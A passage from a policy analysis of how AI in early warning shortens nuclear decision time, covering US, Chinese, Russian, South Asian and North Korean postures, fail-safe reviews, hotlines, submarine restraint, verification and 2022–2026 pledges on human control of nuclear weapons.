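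For the United States and China, the evidence on forces and the evidence on posture support different conclusions. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China to have around 1,500 warheads by 2035. It could then lose more than 97 per cent of them and still have the 40 it needed in the earlier missile-defence example. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) already thought the United States could not feasibly preserve its ability to limit damage from a Chinese attack, and warned that trying would make escalation more likely in a crisis. The growth of China's arsenal since then strengthens their case.

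Yet China is also preparing to launch on warning. If its leaders relied on that option, they would have only minutes to decide. They might regain time as China's nuclear force grew, but only if they trusted it to survive a first strike. China is the country best placed to match American progress in AI, so a long American lead over China is less likely than one over Russia.

A third nuclear power makes this harder to settle. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, describes a shift from a nuclear order led by the United States and Russia to a more volatile one that includes China. To target China's new silos, the United States would need to add 640 warheads to its 1,550. If it did, Russia would see an American force 41 per cent larger and could not be sure the extra warheads were meant for China.

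India and Pakistan have less room for error. In the model, 20 of Pakistan's roughly 170 warheads, or about 12 per cent, would have to survive. The Stimson Center quotes an older argument that India might respond to an expected Pakistani nuclear attack by trying to destroy Pakistan's whole arsenal first. That argument is an outside interpretation of statements by current and former officials, and India's declared policy is still no first use. The Carnegie Endowment finds that India has a clear interest in keeping any conflict non-nuclear, while Pakistan may be tempted to make nuclear threats to avert a conventional defeat.

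During the fighting of May 2025, India struck at least 11 military sites in Pakistan, including Nur Khan airbase, which is next to the headquarters of the agency that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons, according to Foreign Affairs. India also destroyed a radar site in Lahore. The conflict did not become nuclear, which is evidence against the most alarming predictions. But a faster campaign could leave Pakistani leaders unsure whether India was attacking their air force or their nuclear command.

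India and Pakistan are now adding AI to their conventional forces. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* reports that Pakistan's air force held an AI-enabled exercise in February 2026, and that its army is investing in AI mainly to counter India's growing technological advantage. Neither country is known to plan on launching on warning, so losing decision time would more likely lead them to disperse nuclear weapons earlier or authorize more people to launch them. Pakistan is more likely to feel pressure to take these steps, and India would have to deal with the consequences.

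North Korea is the clearest example of how the same odds can look different to each side. Suppose it has 50 warheads and an American strike would destroy each one with 95 per cent probability, independently of the others. The United States would have only an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all, but Kim Jong Un would have only about a 10 per cent chance of keeping five or more. Kim would therefore have good reason to fear an attack, even though American leaders would have good reason not to launch one.

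North Korea's small arsenal gives it considerable protection. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but limited ability to coerce it. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment article warned that an American first strike to disarm the country would start a nuclear war. However, American missile defence might stop the few warheads that survived such a strike, so Kim might have to decide before any missile had been launched. Horowitz expects highly vulnerable states such as North Korea to be most tempted by automation.

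## Measures that add time without taking it from the other side

Missile defence could give a US president longer to judge a small attack but leave Kim Jong Un with less time to decide. Any remedy for short decision time should therefore be judged by its effect on every side's time. Many of the steps a state can take alone give it more time without leaving others with less, because protecting its own forces and checking its own procedures doesn't threaten anyone.

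### Deciding after an attack

A state can gain the most time by planning to ride out an attack. In the two-state model, A's leader would have six hours instead of 15 minutes, provided A expected at least 20 warheads to survive. A would need war plans for whatever forces remained, officers trained to assess the damage, and someone able to give an order hours later. B would lose no time and would no longer have to fear that A might launch on a false alarm.

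Giving up launch on warning seems unlikely to invite an attack on American silos, though critics object that it could. At two warheads per silo, Russia would have to use 800 warheads to destroy about 400 single-warhead missiles. That is more than half of what New START allowed it to deploy, and American submarines could still retaliate. The objection is stronger for a state that keeps most of its warheads in silos, especially if each missile carries several.

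A second objection is that the state would lose its land-based missiles if an attack came anyway. One way to weigh that loss is to compare it with the risk of a mistaken launch, which was 0.002 a year in the earlier false-alarm example. If a mistaken launch would be as disastrous as an enemy attack, launch on warning is worth keeping only if it lowers the yearly chance of attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. If a state estimates that chance at 0.1% without launch on warning, the policy could not lower it enough even by eliminating it.

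Better warning software could reverse this result. If it cut false alarms by 90 percent and leaders were no more inclined to act on those that remained, the break-even figure would fall to 0.02 points. AI in early warning may therefore weaken the case for giving up launch on warning.

B can see A's missiles but not A's plans, so A might have to reassure B by making a quick launch physically impossible, for example by storing warheads away from the missiles. But in a crisis, each side might race to make its missiles ready again. If A needed six hours and B needed two, A would have to start four hours before B to finish at the same time, so it would have to decide with less evidence of danger. The race matters much less if both sides have secure submarines, since neither would lose its deterrent by finishing second.

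Governments are not moving in this direction. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) finds that states with launch-on-warning postures appear to be holding to them more firmly.

### Leaders, links and a mix of forces

Riding out an attack also depends on leaders and communications. In the earlier example, raising A's confidence in each from 94 to 98 per cent would lift its chance of retaliating from 87 to 95 per cent, above the 90 per cent its planners require. A could do this with more places for leaders to shelter, a clear line of succession, and communication links that do not share equipment. None of this would endanger B's weapons. The main risk is that a sudden evacuation of A's leaders could look like preparation for war, so A has reason to rehearse evacuations regularly in peacetime.

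Having several kinds of nuclear force protects against a breakthrough that defeats one of them. Suppose A thinks that each kind has a 30 per cent chance of becoming vulnerable, and that there is also a 5 per cent chance that a single advance in AI would make them all vulnerable.

| Kinds of force | Chance of losing all, if the risks are independent | With the added 5% shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 34% |
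| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% |

Given the shared risk, A needs three kinds of force to stay under its planners' 10 per cent limit. B loses time only if the forces A adds could threaten B's forces.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic check on whether nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States undertook one in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the assumptions that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

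Reviewers could start by listing each place where AI affects what a leader sees, including intelligence software outside the nuclear command system. They could feed false data into a copy of the warning system. They could also check whether the satellite and radar reports share any software, since a single fault in shared software could make a false alarm look confirmed.

A review could also time whole exercises, from the first alert to the president's order. This would show whether the minutes that software saves give the president more time to decide or are used up by extra checks and longer briefings.

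Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism for AI in nuclear systems. Its value would depend on how well officers could work without the software. If a government had cut its warning teams because it relied on AI, assessment without the software might take six minutes instead of the three in Blair's schedule. Switching the AI off would then leave the president four minutes to decide instead of seven.

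Reviews don't reduce a rival's decision time, but they may miss important faults. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team needs both kinds of expertise and enough independence to report unwelcome findings.

### Measures that need a partner

| Measure | Whose time grows | Could anyone lose time? | What a rival can check |
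|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlines and launch notices | Both sides' | Possibly, if a notice goes missing | Whether launches match the notices |
| Shared launch data | Mainly the side with weaker sensors | No | Whether the data agree with its own |
| Restraint in tracking submarines | The submarines' owner | No, but the hunter gives up a military advantage | Very little |
| No attacks on nuclear command | Both sides' | Possibly, because a breach would be more alarming | Physical damage, but few cyber intrusions |
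| Limits on missiles with short flight times | The side within their range | No | Launchers, bases and flight tests |

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. Speed would matter even more in the invented crisis, where an exchange of messages took six hours while AI-aided detection allowed a new military move every hour. If the two governments had agreed in advance on short, translated messages, A's explanation might have reached B within 30 minutes, before B ordered its launchers out. Each message would also need a code to prove it was genuine, since AI can imitate a leader's voice.

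A hotline is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

Launch notices help officers judge an alarm. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending these notices even though it had suspended New START. China and Russia have had a similar agreement since 2009, and India and Pakistan since 2005.

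Suppose a warning centre detects 100 launches a year and is told about 98 of them in advance. If the chance of an attack that year is 1 in 10,000, about one in a million of all launches would be an attack, compared with about one in 20,000 of those without notice. Officers could give the two unannounced launches much more attention, but a launch whose notice was lost, like Norway's in 1995, would also cause more alarm.

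Notices do not cover accidents. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly admit it for two days. Pakistan did not retaliate, but a quick call from New Delhi would have helped Pakistani leaders, particularly if the missile had flown during a crisis.

### The joint warning centre that never opened

The United States and Russia once planned to share launch data continuously. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to this in 1998, and Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum in June 2000 to establish a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers would have sat side by side and compared what their countries' satellites and radars detected. They had already tried this at a temporary centre in Colorado around New Year 2000, when both governments worried that the date change might cause computer faults.

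The Moscow centre never opened. The two governments could not agree on who would pay taxes and who would be liable for damage, and worsening relations ended later attempts to revive it. The two governments also planned a joint research satellite, RAMOS, but the project ended in 2004 before launch.

Such a centre would help Russia most, because its warning satellites appear to be failing. Data on rocket plumes would be of little use for finding parked launchers, so sharing them would not shorten anyone's decision time. But Russia could learn only so much from American data about an American attack. Suppose an alarm leads Russian leaders to put the chance of attack at 9 per cent, and the American data show no launches. If the United States were attacking, it would presumably send false data showing the same thing, so the Russian estimate should stay at 9 per cent.

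Sensors that both countries ran together would be harder to falsify. If an American attacker had only a 10 per cent chance of making a joint sensor show nothing, a report of no launches would lower Russia's estimate of the chance of an attack to about 1 per cent. The data-sharing centre would have been most useful in cases involving research rockets, launches by other countries or faults in one side's equipment. Those cases include several of the best-known false alarms.

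### Leaving submarines and command systems alone

The United States, Russia or China could agree to keep attack submarines and underwater drones out of the waters where another country's missile submarines patrol. This could restore hours of decision time. If an agreement persuaded the planners with five submarines at sea that the chance of losing each one was 60 per cent instead of 70, the chance of losing all five would fall from 17 to 8 per cent, which is within their limit.

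They might not be persuaded, because they could not easily check that the hunters had stayed away. The side doing the hunting might also refuse to give up a means of limiting damage in a nuclear war.

Su and colleagues propose starting with rules of conduct instead of limits on technology. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other. China, France, Russia and the United States have joined a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned naval encounters in the western Pacific. New rules could cover uncrewed vehicles, for example by setting a minimum distance from crewed submarines. Such rules would reduce the danger of collisions but would not stop a state from tracking submarines at long range. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested AI on sonar data as a way to track Chinese submarines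 without going near them.

A promise not to attack nuclear command systems has some precedent. In 1971, Washington and Moscow agreed to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Their 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities restricted interference with each other's command networks in peacetime. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every January, but that promise covers reactors and similar sites rather than command systems.

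Such a promise would make attacks on warning systems rarer, but any that still happened would be more frightening because the victim would be less inclined to believe they were made for conventional military reasons. It would also not bind a third country, such as Ukraine. It would therefore work best with a hotline and a commitment to explain any damage quickly.

Cyber operations make compliance harder to judge. Su and colleagues cite discussions in which Chinese and American experts identified three dangers: spying on command networks, attacks on systems that serve both nuclear and other purposes, and intrusions by third parties hoping to provoke a war. If only sabotage were banned, officers who found foreign code would have to guess whether it was meant for spying or sabotage. Banning all intrusion would be clearer, but intelligence agencies would be reluctant to accept it.

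### What inspectors could verify

Limits on missiles with short flight times are the easiest of these measures to verify. In the two-state model, A's decision time would rise from four minutes to 19 if B withdrew the missiles that arrive in 15 minutes. B would also gain time if A withdrew its own. Moving land-based missiles back within range would take days and other states might see it, so the limit would also give earlier warning of a crisis. However, submarines could still approach a coast unseen.

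The INF Treaty shows that rivals can inspect such limits. Inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so they measured the neutrons coming from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Both sides could accept the result because trained experts could check this physical measurement.

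Nobody has an equivalent test for AI. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for examining the inside of a neural network cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Even a perfect inspection would be valid only until the next software update. A state would also be reluctant to show a rival how it finds launchers, because the rival could then hide its own better.

Negotiators could instead limit tracking equipment that takes years to build. Other states can count satellites in orbit and missiles at forward bases, and they could find at least some large seabed sensor arrays. But they could not tell whether a radar satellite was watching crops or missile garrisons, or whether software had made an existing fleet of satellites much more useful. Such limits would slow a rival's progress but would not rule out a sudden improvement.

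The legal basis for inspection has also shrunk. According to a working paper for the 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026), the end of New START left no binding, verifiable agreement on the size or deployment of nuclear-weapon states' arsenals. If governments negotiate a new agreement, AI might help inspectors, for example by comparing satellite images with declared numbers of missiles.

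### Pledges on human control

While arms control has weakened, governments have made more promises about whether a person or an AI decides to use nuclear weapons.

| Date | Who | What people are to control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, with France and Britain | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Matching statements after a meeting |
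| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Adopted, but not legally binding |
| May 2026 | NPT Review Conference | Nuclear weapons "at all times", in an early draft | Removed before the talks failed |
| December 2026 | Parties to the nuclear ban treaty | All nuclear weapons | An appeal to states that stayed away |

The 2022 pledge is the broadest that nuclear-armed states have made. "Informing" a decision includes early warning, so the pledge requires human involvement there as well as at launch. It does not ban AI from warning systems. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea odd when he first proposed it in 2021, and that it got into the American policy review partly because they had more pressing concerns.

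The Biden–Xi statement of 16 November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi said he "wouldn't call it an agreement", because the two governments simply put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. He added that putting the promise into practice would require knowing how each military uses AI, which both keep secret. Messmer suggests extending the statement to all nuclear-armed states, or asking each to make its own if they cannot agree on a joint one.

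The number of states that have made such a pledge depends on what counts as one. The nuclear decision-making benchmark paper found seven that had done so in some form. Su and colleagues said in 2025 that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", which leaves room for a later change.

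Some states without nuclear weapons dislike these pledges for a different reason. The United States wanted a sentence on human control in a 2023 declaration on military AI but dropped it while seeking other countries' support. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states had worried in private that the sentence might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

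In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect, and it put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee on 6 November as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations also lists a vote of 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States, Britain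 and France had already promised not to let machines launch missiles, so their votes do not mean that they want to. They may have objected to outside demands on their command systems.

The NPT Review Conference of April and May 2026 made less progress. Many states supported the first draft's call for human control, and several wanted stronger wording, according to Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the conference president removed the call the day before the conference ended, leaving a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of new technologies.

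The same revision removed measures that bear more directly on decision time. The previous draft had called on nuclear-weapon states to keep their forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and to agree on notifications and data exchange. The new draft called on them only to "explore voluntary measures". The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) adds that the final version also omitted the first draft's references to entanglement and to interference with command and control.

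Even that version failed, mainly for reasons unrelated to AI. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and that Iran refused to accept it. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and the next is due in 2031.

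On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### Who decides, and for how long

A leader with six hours to decide and a leader with 30 seconds could both comply with the American, French and British pledge and with the Biden–Xi statement. The General Assembly came closest to addressing this difference when members expressed concern, in the resolution's preamble, that AI could lead to "shortened action and response windows". But they demanded human control and oversight without setting a minimum time for a decision.

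The time available also affects how meaningful human control is. The Nuclear Threat Initiative questions how much control a leader has if AI has shortened decision time so much that people must rely on AI to keep up. A president with one minute and a single recommendation on a screen is still formally in charge, but might have little real control over the decision.

Governments could promise to maintain forces and communications that let a leader wait until after an attack before deciding whether to retaliate. Rivals could check part of this by observing how many submarines were in port and whether the state kept airborne command posts. Governments could also promise to give the leader any minutes that AI saves in early warning, instead of using them to launch sooner. Only the state's own officers could check that, perhaps during a fail-safe review.

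Su and colleagues think that recognising the dangers of launch on warning, especially when AI supplies the warning, could help start talks. Russia, China and the United States would each have to discuss a posture it is keeping or still building.
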